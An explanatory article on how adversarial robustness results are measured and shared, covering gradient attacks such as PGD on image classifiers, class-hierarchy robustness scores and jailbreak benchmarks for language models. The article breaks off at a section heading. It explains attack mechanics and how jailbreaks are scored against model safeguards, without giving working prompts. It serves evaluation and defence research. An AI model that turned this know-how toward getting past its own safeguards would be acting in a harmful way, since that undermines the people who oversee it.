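# Shared datasets, taxonomies and evaluation code in adversarial robustness research

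## What a robustness result depends on and what researchers release

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep working properly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Most early research concerned image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. Much of the newer work concerns language models, where failure usually means complying with a request the model should refuse. In both areas, researchers build on material that others have released, such as test images, test requests, lists of classes or harms, trained models, attack programs and scoring programs. A group that proposes a defence typically runs a published attack on a published test set and compares its score with those in earlier papers. The usefulness of that comparison depends on what the score measures and how much of the procedure behind it other people can obtain.

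### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which added a pattern too faint to see to a photograph and tested it on GoogLeNet, a classifier for the large photograph collection ImageNet. GoogLeNet classified the original as a panda and the altered copy as a gibbon, as shown in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

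The pattern came from the classifier itself. A loss function gives a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label, and its gradient with respect to the image shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

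Here x is the image, y its correct label and L the loss. They used ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store. To explain why such a small change is enough, they start from a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still changes by only ε. A photograph has many thousands of inputs, so these small changes can add up to a large shift.

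An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon, so a test needs rules, which are called the threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For images, the main limit on capability is the perturbation budget, again written ε, which is the largest change allowed under a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. A white-box attacker knows the model and its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and read its outputs. Carlini and colleagues argue that claims about a defence are not falsifiable without a threat model, and that an attack outside the stated budget does not refute a defence whose developers never claimed it would withstand such an attack. They concede that real attackers have no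 reason to respect a norm, but argue that a model that fails even this narrow test will almost certainly fail broader ones.

### Robust accuracy and why attacks only bound it

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy counts an image only if the model is right about every permitted version of it. In the definition that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use for their public leaderboard,

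robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ]

where n is the number of test images, f(x) the class that the model picks, and Δ the set of changes that the threat model allows. The bracket counts as 1 when the statement inside it holds and as 0 otherwise.

Robustness is hard to establish because the system must be right for every permitted version of a picture. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a public set of small colour pictures in ten classes, is ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value move up to eight steps in either direction on a 255-step scale. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so even if they move only in whole steps, there are up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions of one picture, a number with almost 3,800 digits. Random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random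 trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing it. Croce and colleagues note that exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no efficient general method is known.

Researchers therefore run an attack, a program that searches the permitted set for a version of the image that the model misclassifies, and report the share of images for which the search fails. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the model on the altered image. But a search can fail either because no adversarial example exists or because the attack missed one, so the reported share is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

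Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly before any attack. A weak attack finds adversarial examples for 30 of those, leaving a score of 60%. A stronger attack under the same threat model finds them for 50, leaving 40%. The classifier is the same in both runs, so its robust accuracy is at most 40%, and the first score overstated it by at least 20 points. The two attacks may also break different images. If the weak attack broke five that the stronger one missed, combining the results lowers the upper bound to 35%.

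Published results show the same decline. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that scored 87.3% on unaltered images. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, it scored 56.1% against the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. Most figures in the literature are therefore upper bounds, and a later attack can lower any of them. Certified methods instead prove a lower bound, though Croce and colleagues find that these proofs often understate robustness badly.

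The other common score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines it for images as the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies after a change no larger than ε, which makes it 100% minus the measured robust accuracy. But papers differ on whether to include inputs that the model already misclassified before the attack. Calculated from the figures of Mądry and colleagues, the twenty-step attack's success rate is 54.2% over all images and about 47.5% over those the model originally classified correctly. Cinà and colleagues add that an attack can do well at one value of ε and poorly at another, so a success rate measured at one value may not hold at others.

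### How PGD works, and how it fails

The seven-step and twenty-step attacks above are both projected gradient descent (PGD), the method on which most image evaluations rest. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set out its steps. The attack starts from a random point within the budget around the original image. It computes the gradient of the loss at that point and moves each pixel value by a step size α in the direction that raises the loss. Then comes the projection: wherever a step has carried a value outside the budget, the attack puts it back at the nearest permitted value. In symbols, for the ℓ∞ norm,

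xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

and the attack repeats the two operations a fixed number of times. Take a pixel value of 100 with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it goes to 105, then to 107, then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

The threat model does not fix the attack's step size, number of steps, number of random starts or loss function, and all of them affect the score. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, another classifier from Mądry and colleagues scored 93.2% against 40 steps from one start and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starts. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) trace many overestimates of robustness to a fixed step size and the usual choice of loss, so they built AutoAttack,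 a package of attacks that users don't need to tune.

A robustness result also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model picks any wrong class, so it raises the loss for the correct label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model picks one particular wrong class, so it lowers the loss for that class. The targeted task is harder because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Tramèr and colleagues observe that papers tend to report whichever results support the stronger claim, which means targeted results for a proposed attack and untargeted results for a proposed defence. The choice can also have a substantive reason. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ran targeted attacks on ImageNet because many of its classes are similar, and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not be a meaningful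 failure.

PGD can also fail because of gradient masking, a defect that deprives an attack of useful gradients without making the model robust. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the raw scores by a large constant doesn't change their ranking, so the model classifies every image as before. But the probability of the top class comes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the loss to zero, and PGD has no direction in which to move. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in which nearly all gradient entries were zero for this reason. Dividing its raw scores by a constant restored the gradients, and PGD then gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of the model's robust accuracy.

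Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations and found that seven relied on this defect. They defeated six completely and one partially, each within the threat model of the original paper. They also list warning signs of the defect, such as a one-step attack that succeeds more often than a many-step attack, or an attack that may change images without limit but still fails on some of them.

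Because of these failures, researchers distinguish between standard and adaptive attacks. A standard attack runs with fixed settings on every model. Researchers design an adaptive attack for a particular defence, after studying how that defence might be blocking the search. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", since a defender has to show that no attack works, and they consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very little use. Tramèr and colleagues found that even adaptive tests can overstate robustness. They lowered the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they attacked, although almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks by their own developers. The code for all thirteen was public or available on request, which had not prevented the inflated scores but did help outsiders find the errors.

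### The same idea in language models

In tests of language models the picture gives way to a request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe the procedure in terms that fit most published work. Researchers begin with a set of harmful requests, an attack transforms each request or changes the model's settings, the model responds, and a judge decides whether the response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. With up to K attempts per request, the usual formula, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it out in words and symbols, comes to

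attack success rate = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[the judge accepts at least one of the K responses to request i]

This resembles the image case, with two important differences. First, text has no natural perturbation budget. Beyer and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker can usually write almost anything, so *AdversariaLLM*, their software toolbox for such tests, tracks effort instead, measured in queries, time and computation. Second, effort greatly affects the score. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

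The second difference is the judge. With images, an attack succeeds when two labels don't match, and measurement errors can only overstate robustness. A judge can miss a harmful response or count a harmless one as harmful. The measured attack success rate for a language model can therefore be above or below the true rate, so measured robustness is no longer an upper bound on true robustness. Chouldechova and colleagues make this point by distinguishing the judge from the ideal success criterion it stands in for, which researchers usually cannot apply directly.

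### What each release fixes

Researchers can release six kinds of material, and each pins down a different part of the result.

| Released material | What it fixes | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and labels | The cases in the test and, for images, the correct answers | The subset that a group samples |
| Class hierarchy or harm taxonomy | Which errors or harms belong together, and so how to group and weigh results | The number of cases behind each category |
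| Model weights | The model under attack | Numerical precision, system instructions, sampling settings |
| Attack code | The search method and its default settings | The settings a user chooses, and whether the attack suits the defence |
| Judge | The rule that turns a response into a success or a failure | Whether the rule matches what people would call harmful |
| Outputs (altered images or model responses) | The evidence behind the score | How any other model would respond |

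Carlini and colleagues regard source code as the definitive description of a defence, because a conference paper rarely has room for every detail. They also ask researchers to release the exact weights they tested. Without released code, evaluators have to re-implement the defence themselves, and Carlini and colleagues report that in the study of the 2018 defences this took five times as long as the evaluation.

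For language models, the weights and code are not always enough to reproduce a result. Beyer and colleagues give the example of the chat template, the fixed text that a program wraps around each message before the model receives it. Some templates insert the current date, so the same script sends a different input on a different day. Beyer and colleagues' toolbox therefore saves the complete sequence of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, at every step. Correcting how tokens were handled raised attack success rates by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, requests and attack algorithms. Even when all of these match, different hardware can produce slightly different results.

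Outputs receive less attention than code, but they are the easiest material to check. A reader with an altered image and the model's weights can measure the change, run the model once and confirm the error without trusting the attack code. Saved responses from a language model are weaker evidence because someone still has to judge them, but a second judge can score the same text.

### Reproducible, comparable, valid

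A result is reproducible if others can obtain it again with the same material and procedure. Two results are comparable if the difference between them comes from the models and not from how researchers tested them. A result is valid to the extent that its score measures the robustness it is supposed to measure.

Releases help most directly with reproducibility, but making results comparable takes more. Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical analogy to explain that a new treatment's two-year survival rate exceeding the old treatment's three-year rate does not show that the new one is better. Comparing a success rate over 90 attempts with a rate over one attempt is the same mistake. Cinà and colleagues find similar mismatches in image research, where papers use different models and metrics, unverified rewrites of attack code and unequal computing budgets. Using an identical procedure does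 not guarantee comparability either. If PGD runs with the same settings on two classifiers and only one masks its gradients, that one will look more robust than it is.

Nguyen and colleagues show that a score can be reproducible and still wrong. They ran one attack with 50 requests on each of three language models, 150 cases in all. Their first judge checked responses against a list of refusal phrases and counted a success if at least one response to a request contained none of them. By that rule, the attack succeeded in 144 cases, or 96.0%. The rule is deterministic, so anyone who applies it to the same responses will get the same score. A second judge, a language model instructed to consider refusal, specificity and persuasiveness, found 4 successes, or 2.7%.

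Nguyen and colleagues note that disagreement alone does not show which judge was wrong, and they had not validated the second judge against human labels. The evidence against the first judge comes from their review of one selected response to each of the 50 requests given to one model, for which the phrase list had reported 100% success. In 31 of the 50 responses, the model only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor answering it. Calculating a correct rate to replace 96.0% would require independent labels for all the saved responses, because the review covered only one of several responses per request.

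## Experiments with class hierarchies in image classification

Robust accuracy counts every mistake equally, so mistaking a cat for a dog lowers the score as much as mistaking it for a truck. Since 2021, several groups have also tried to measure the size of a mistake by arranging the classes in a tree and checking how far up the tree an attack can push the model's answer. The tree then becomes part of the test material, and changing it can give a very different score even with the same model, images and attack.

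### Where the trees come from

The leaves of a class hierarchy are the fine classes that the classifier chooses between, and each node above them is a coarse class. CIFAR-100, a sister dataset of CIFAR-10, has 100 fine classes in 20 groups of five. The trees group, for example, contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. For CIFAR-10, researchers usually split the ten classes into six animals and four vehicles. ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, a database of English that places each word meaning under broader ones. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024), a study of how well classifiers generalise to unfamiliar images, uses the WordNet tree to rate mistaking a cat for a dog as less serious than mistaking a cat for a car.

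iNaturalist-H takes its tree from biology. Bertinetto and colleagues built the dataset in 2020 from a 2019 collection of wildlife photographs. It covers 1,010 species under a single root, with 3 kingdoms, 4 phyla, 9 classes, 34 orders, 57 families and 72 genera in between, which makes eight levels in all. The branches are very uneven: a kingdom holds 337 species on average, with a standard deviation of 274.

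One tree is based on vocabulary, another on ancestry, and the CIFAR groups on someone's judgment of which classes belong together. None of the three directly measures how much harm a mistake would do, although concern about harm is the usual reason for using a tree.

### Errors that leave the coarse class

Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the example of a self-driving car, for which confusing a traffic sign with a pedestrian is far worse than confusing a bus with a pickup truck. They define a hierarchical adversarial example by four conditions:

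1. The model assigns the unaltered image to the correct fine class.
2. A person cannot tell the altered image from the original. In practice, the change stays within the perturbation budget.
3. The model assigns the altered image to a wrong fine class.
4. That wrong class belongs to a different coarse class.

The first three conditions define an ordinary adversarial example, and only the fourth depends on the tree. The definition leads to two scores. Fine robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model still assigns to the correct class. Coarse robust accuracy is the share it assigns to any class in the correct group.

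Ma and colleagues first checked where errors go under ordinary, untargeted PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. Their main test model had gone through adversarial training, which replaces the training images with adversarial versions of them. On CIFAR-10, 75.56% of this model's errors stayed in the right coarse class, and on CIFAR-100, 39.06% did. If f is the fine robust accuracy and s the share of errors that stay in the group, then

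coarse robust accuracy = f + (1 − f) · s

At s = 0.7556, a CIFAR-10 model with a fine robust accuracy of 50% has a coarse robust accuracy of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7556, or 87.8%, under the same attack. A CIFAR-100 model with the same fine accuracy would reach 69.5%.

Whether 75.56% is high depends on how often an error would stay in the group by chance. Ma and colleagues give 50% for CIFAR-10 and 5% for CIFAR-100, which is the chance of picking the right one of 2 or 20 coarse classes. But an error cannot land on the correct fine class, and the CIFAR-10 groups differ in size, so the chance rates are slightly lower. If the model picks one of the nine wrong CIFAR-10 classes at random, an animal stays among the animals with probability 5/9 and a vehicle among the vehicles with probability 3/9. With equal numbers of errors in each class, the average is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/90, or 46.7%. For CIFAR-100 it is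 4/99, or 4.0%. The lower of the two reported percentages is therefore the more remarkable one, because errors stay in the group almost ten times as often as they would by chance on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.6 times as often on CIFAR-10.

The share of errors that stay within the correct group is almost the same with and without the attack. A model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's outputs on the original and altered image, made 77.39% of its errors within the correct group on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 77.14% under attack. But the attack caused many more errors overall, so the model's coarse error rate rose from 4.3% to 11.9%. Ma and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that an image altered by untargeted PGD is as ineffective at damaging hierarchical robustness as an unaltered one. They are right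 that untargeted PGD is a weak test of whether an attacker could force errors that cross between groups, because it moves the image towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach.

### A targeted attack on the coarse class

Their own attack therefore targets the fine classes outside the correct group. For a photograph of a cat in CIFAR-10, these are airplane, automobile, ship and truck. The attack picks one of them and runs targeted PGD. If the model then predicts that class, the attack has succeeded and stops. Otherwise it starts again with another class, and it fails only if it has tried them all without success.

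This takes a lot of computation on CIFAR-100, where each image has 95 possible targets. An image that withstands the attack requires 19,000 gradient steps at 200 steps per target, and Ma and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 randomly chosen images. The stopping rule is also stricter than their definition. If the attack targets "truck" and the model predicts "ship", the algorithm as printed records a failure for that target, although the image meets all four conditions. Coarse robust accuracy measured this way could therefore be too high.

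They also propose a defence, the hierarchical adversarially robust (HAR) network. One network predicts the coarse class, a separate network for each coarse class predicts the fine class within it, and the two probabilities are multiplied:

P(fine class | image) = P(fine class | coarse class, image) · P(coarse class | image)

If the coarse network gives "animal" a probability of 0.9 and the animal network gives "cat" 0.6, then "cat" ends up with 0.54. Each network goes through adversarial training separately. The CIFAR-10 results with a budget of 8/255 were:

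| Training and design | Fine accuracy, unaltered images | Coarse robust accuracy, untargeted PGD | Coarse robust accuracy, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, single network | 92.88% | 79.73% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training, single network | 84.31% | 87.40% | 72.00% |
| Adversarial training, HAR | 79.80% | 86.38% | 79.52% |
| TRADES, single network | 79.70% | 88.15% | 79.76% |
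| TRADES, HAR | 77.78% | 86.07% | 81.23% |

The undefended model appears to have reasonable coarse robustness under untargeted PGD but has none under the targeted attack. The ranking of the two designs also reverses. HAR appears to make coarse robustness slightly worse under untargeted PGD, but under the targeted attack it improves coarse robustness by 7.52 points with adversarial training and 1.47 points with TRADES.

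A side experiment by Ma and colleagues showed an even sharper reversal. They trained a single network with an extra loss term that penalised leaving the coarse class. Under untargeted PGD, its coarse robust accuracy was 87.40%, compared with 84.11% for a network trained without the term. Under the targeted attack, its accuracy dropped to 22.34%, while the plain network's was 77.44%. The cause is unclear, but the result fits a familiar pattern in which a defence does well against the attack used in its training and fails when the attacker's goal changes.

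The gains from HAR depend heavily on the dataset. They exceed 10 points on a 25-class subset of CIFAR-100 with five groups. On the full CIFAR-100, against the targeted attack with 200 steps per target, they shrink to 0.4 points with adversarial training and 0.1 with TRADES. These gains amount to four images and one image out of 1,000, well below the sampling error of about 1.4 points for a score near 24%. HAR also lowers ordinary fine accuracy on the full CIFAR-100 by ten points, and its 21 small networks together have about four times as many parameters as the single network. Ma and colleagues call the improvement on CIFAR-100 significant, but their results support that description only for the two smaller datasets.

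One of their CIFAR-100 tables also looks wrong. The untargeted results for budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 match to two decimal places in nearly every cell, although doubling the budget cut the targeted scores by a third or more. The most likely cause is a copying error, which anyone with saved predictions for each image could check in minutes.

### Severity on a biological tree

A two-level tree can only record whether an error crossed between groups, but the eight levels of iNaturalist-H make it possible to measure how far the error went. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) does this using hierarchical distance, the height of the lowest node that the correct and predicted classes share. Two species in the same genus are at distance 1, two in the same family but different genera are at distance 2, and a mushroom and a bird, which share only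 the root, are at distance 7.

They built three attacks, each of which is PGD with a different loss and a chosen height h:

- The Lower Hierarchical Attack (LHA) pushes the image towards classes at distance h or less, which produces mild errors.
- The Greater Hierarchical Attack (GHA) uses only classes at distance h or more. At h = 1 it includes every wrong class and is the same as ordinary PGD.
- The Node-based Hierarchical Attack (NHA) treats the nodes at height h as the classes. In principle a node's probability is the sum over all species beneath it, but to save time the attack gives each node the highest raw score among its species. With h = 6 it tries to make the model get the kingdom wrong.

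They report two numbers for each attack, robust accuracy and the average mistake, which is the mean hierarchical distance over the misclassified images.

Their defence is a training curriculum called CHAT. The model first learns to separate the kingdoms. At each later stage the classifier moves down one level, every new class starts with the weights of its parent, and adversarial training continues with the finer labels. The switches come after 2%, 4%, 6%, 15%, 25% and 35% of training, so most of the time goes to the species. On the test set, CHAT raised robust accuracy by an average of 1.45 points against LHA, 1.72 against GHA and 1.91 against NHA, and it lowered the average mistake by 0.16 to 0.18. (The abstract gives an overall gain of 1.85 points, which is higher than the mean of those three figures.)

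The gains are modest, and the baseline is very low. With a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy against ordinary PGD on the validation images rose from 4.31% to 6.07%. In a comparison with identical settings and a smaller budget, training without the curriculum gave 11.07%, the curriculum without inherited weights 11.90%, and the full method 12.15%. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning coarse classes first. Spacing the switches evenly lowered the score to 10.52%, so the schedule matters more than the inherited weights.

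### How averaging over errors misleads

The average mistake can fall when a model makes more errors, because it is averaged only over misclassified images. Suppose model A misclassifies 10 of 100 images, all at height 3, so its average mistake is 3.0. Model B makes the same 10 errors and 30 more at height 1, so its average mistake is (10 × 3 + 30 × 1)/40, or 1.5. Averaging over all 100 images instead gives 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, which correctly ranks A ahead of B.

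*Hier-COS* (2025), which proposes a classifier built around the class tree, repeats an earlier criticism that the errors-only average favours models with "better, but more mistakes". It also criticises the all-image average, which mainly follows ordinary accuracy and can hide how bad the errors are. The two averages can give opposite rankings on real data. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) compares sets of text descriptions for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it to text. On the food dataset Food-101, without any attack, one set has a better (lower) errors-only average than another, 2.45 against 2.51, but a worse all-image average, 0.23 against 0.22.

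The results of Jeanneret and colleagues allow the same check for attacks. The first two columns of figures below are their results for a model trained without the curriculum and attacked with a budget of 4/255. The last column is the average mistake multiplied by the share of images misclassified.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Average mistake (errors only) | Mean distance over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
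| Ordinary PGD | 12.33% | 3.20 | 2.81 |
| LHA, h = 6 | 12.25% | 3.17 | 2.78 |
| GHA, h = 6 | 18.42% | 3.33 | 2.72 |
| NHA, h = 3 | 16.39% | 3.41 | 2.85 |
| NHA, h = 6 | 23.12% | 3.36 | 2.58 |

The attack on kingdoms (NHA with h = 6) causes more severe mistakes on average than ordinary PGD, but it fails so often that it does the least damage of the five attacks over all images. The attack on biological orders (NHA with h = 3) comes out ahead on both measures, though only narrowly on damage over all images.

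This model misclassified 68.6% of the images before any attack, and the attacks did not change those images. They still count in the average distance of the mistakes, and they make up more than three quarters of the errors under PGD. That explains why PGD barely changed the average, from 3.21 to 3.20. Subtracting the earlier errors shows that PGD caused new errors on about 19 in every 100 images, at an average distance of about 3.2, while the attack on kingdoms caused them on about 8, at about 4.6. Jeanneret and colleagues plotted the new errors separately, and there NHA raised the average distance by 0.86 to 1.67 over PGD.

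Their result for CHAT holds despite the flaw, because the curriculum reduced both the number of errors and their average distance. With a budget of 8/255, the mean distance over all validation images fell from 3.55 to 3.28.

Even a well-chosen average distance cannot be compared between trees because, as *Hier-COS* points out, distances of this kind depend on a tree's height, balance and branching. Random guessing is a useful reference. The numbers of species that Jeanneret and colleagues publish for each level imply that a wrong species picked at random on iNaturalist-H would be at an average distance of about 5.5, so an observed average of 3.2 means that errors are much closer to the true class than random ones would be. On Food-101, whose tree has a height of 4, no error can reach a distance of 5.5.

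### Whether robust models follow the hierarchy

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) found in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* that a single overall accuracy figure hides large differences between classes. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 52.1% against PGD overall, but 71.6% on automobiles and 25.3% on cats. They tested four defences against five attacks, and automobiles were the most robust class and cats the least in every combination. They infer that the dataset plays a large part in class-wise robustness. Stronger attacks also reduce accuracy most on the weak classes. Switching from the one-step attack to PGD lowered this model's accuracy by 16 points on cats and 10 on automobiles.

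These differences affect the chance baseline. Animals account for 72% of that model's errors under PGD, and a random error on an animal is more likely to stay within its group because the animal group has more classes. Weighting the baseline by each class's share of the errors raises it from 46.7% to 49.3%. The 50% that Ma and colleagues used is therefore close to the weighted baseline, although the reasoning behind it is less sound.

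Tian and colleagues also report how a TRADES model classified 1,000 cat images under a strengthened version of PGD. It classified 262 correctly and labelled 254 as dogs. Of the 738 errors, 97 (13%) were vehicle labels, compared with the 44% expected if errors were random. Before the attack, the proportion was 14%. This agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding that attacks multiply errors without much changing which classes images are mistaken for.

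In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) looked for a class hierarchy in the network's weights. They removed the parts that make a network non-linear, which leaves one list of weights per class, and measured how similar the lists were for each pair of classes. In adversarially trained models, the CIFAR-10 classes formed two blocks, animals and vehicles, with similarity close to +1 within a block and close to −1 between blocks. The blocks were not clear in ordinary models. They then added a penalty that strengthens the blocks, which raised robust accuracy against AutoAttack from 46.58% to 47.21% for the best saved version of the model and from 41.90% to 43.21% for the last.

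They also report that an untargeted attack on a robust model almost never turns a vehicle into an animal, and they take this as a sign of how well such a model has learned the hierarchy. In the data of Ma and colleagues, however, undefended models follow the hierarchy at least as closely under untargeted attack. Under PGD, 80.00% of the errors of their undefended CIFAR-10 model stayed within the group, compared with 75.56% for the adversarially trained model. The difference appears when the attack has to move an image into the other group, which succeeds on every image for the undefended model and on 28% of them for the robust one.

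Fine and coarse robustness can move in opposite directions. When Tian and colleagues replaced the background of every cat picture with white, fine robust accuracy on cats rose from 26.2% to 40.3%. But the number of cats misclassified as vehicles also rose, from 97 to 155, so coarse robust accuracy fell from 90.3% to 84.5%. When they also changed the training, fine accuracy rose to 43.5% and coarse accuracy fell to 81.7%. Tian and colleagues present both steps as improvements, since their goal was to raise fine accuracy.

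### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer work applies the idea to larger models and looser threat models, and uses more varied trees. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, tested versions of CLIP that three earlier groups had fine-tuned for robustness. They attacked the classes one level above the leaves in the ImageNet tree, such as "equine" in place of "horse" and "zebra". All three did poorly on these superclasses. The altered images also caused errors on the original fine classes, and the errors increased with the attack budget. They conclude that training only against attacks on fine classes leaves models vulnerable to attacks on superclasses, and they propose training on several levels at once.

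For ImageNet, they use WordNet. For datasets without a hierarchy, they ask ChatGPT to generate the superclasses and then review them by hand. They note that a single prompt can produce a hierarchy within seconds. This makes such tests easy to set up but hard to repeat without the hierarchy itself, since the same prompt may return different groups another day and doesn't include the manual corrections.

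Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, made their own tree for ImageNet, with eight coarse classes: fish, bird, reptile, clothes, food, vehicle, electrical device and dog. It covers 393 of the 1,000 fine classes. Their classifier first picks a coarse class and then a fine one within it. Their coarse-level attack concentrates on the pixels most relevant to the decision. It changed the coarse class for 87.1% to 99.3% of images, depending on the budget, while adapted PGD changed it for all of them.

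Those rates are hard to compare with the 0.00% that Ma and colleagues found for undefended networks, because the experiments differ in almost every respect. Heidarizadeh and colleagues target only the second most probable coarse class, while Ma and colleagues try every class outside the group. Heidarizadeh and colleagues count their fine-level attack as successful when the fine class changes and the coarse class stays the same, which Ma and colleagues set aside as a mild error.

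*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) uses the WordNet hierarchy to make its evaluation harder for the attacker. The attack generates a new image from a text description, so it doesn't have to stay close to an original image. This makes causing any wrong ImageNet label too easy to be informative. The evaluation therefore uses a more abstract label from higher in the hierarchy and counts an attack as successful only if the classifier's prediction falls outside that broader class. The level of abstraction is thus a test setting that affects the success rate, as a perturbation budget does.

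### What two studies must share

The cat images of Tian and colleagues show how much the choice of class hierarchy alone can affect the results. The table below shows the results of applying four groupings to the same 1,000 predictions, with the same model and attack.

| Coarse class that contains "cat" | Coarse robust accuracy on cat images |
|---|---|
| Cat only | 26.2% |
| Cat and dog | 51.6% |
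| The four mammals (cat, deer, dog, horse) | 68.2% |
| All six animals | 90.3% |

Coarse robust accuracy is comparable between two studies only if they use the same class tree, exclude the same classes, and map a model's output to a coarse class in the same way. To do this mapping, one can look up the parent of the predicted fine class, add up the probabilities of all fine classes in each group, or give a model like CLIP the names of the coarse classes directly. These methods can give different answers. If "cat" has a probability of 0.4 and three vehicles have 0.2 each, the first method returns "animal" and the second returns "vehicle".

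The release should also include the attack targets, the rule for success and the rule for choosing which images to attack. In a supplementary test, Jeanneret and colleagues combined NHA with AutoAttack and attacked every image whose biological order the model had right, even if it already had the species wrong. Compared with their usual procedure at a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was almost the same, at 16.65% and 16.39%, but the average mistake rose from 3.41 to 4.32. The release should also state whether a severity score is averaged over all images or only over errors. Jeanneret and colleagues released their code and models, so others can check most of these choices. A file with the correct and predicted class for each image would be smaller and in one respect more useful, because anyone could rescore the results with another tree or another way of averaging. It could not replace a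 new attack, because an image altered to cross one boundary may not be the worst case for another.

Sharing a class tree makes scores comparable, but it does not make them a good measure of how serious errors are. CIFAR-100 puts bus and bicycle in one group of vehicles and streetcar in another, so mistaking a bus for a streetcar counts as a serious error, while mistaking it for a bicycle does not. Dong and colleagues give "car" as the parent of both "freight car" and "taxi". Ma and colleagues warn that errors across coarse classes raise ethical concerns when the labels involve gender or age. Yet in the CIFAR-100 tree they use, baby, boy, girl, man and woman all belong to the coarse class "people", so a model's coarse robust accuracy would not fall even if an attacker could make it confuse any of them with any other.

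## Comparisons of harm and attack taxonomies for language models

Grouping affects scores for language models as much as for image classifiers, but language-model tests are grouped in two ways. A harm taxonomy sorts requests by the bad outcome a compliant model would contribute to, such as cybercrime or harassment. An attack taxonomy sorts jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get past a model's safeguards, by how they generally work. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) already treated the two as separate, because many techniques can lead to the same harm and any of them may lead to other harms too. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used both taxonomies in an experiment with 17 attacks and 160 forbidden questions from 16 categories, which gives 2,720 combinations for each model when every attack is paired with every question.

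The harm and attack labels are independent of each other, but Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that some attacks work better on some harms than on others. (MLCommons is a nonprofit association of companies and academics that develops AI benchmarks.) The average success rates for each harm and each attack therefore cannot show how well a given attack works on a given harm. Suppose two attacks and two harms all have an average success rate of 50%. Each attack may succeed half the time on both harms, or it may always succeed on one and never on the other. In the second case, a company worried about only one of the harms would need to defend against only one of the attacks, but the averages would not show which one.

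### Harm schemes and prompt counts

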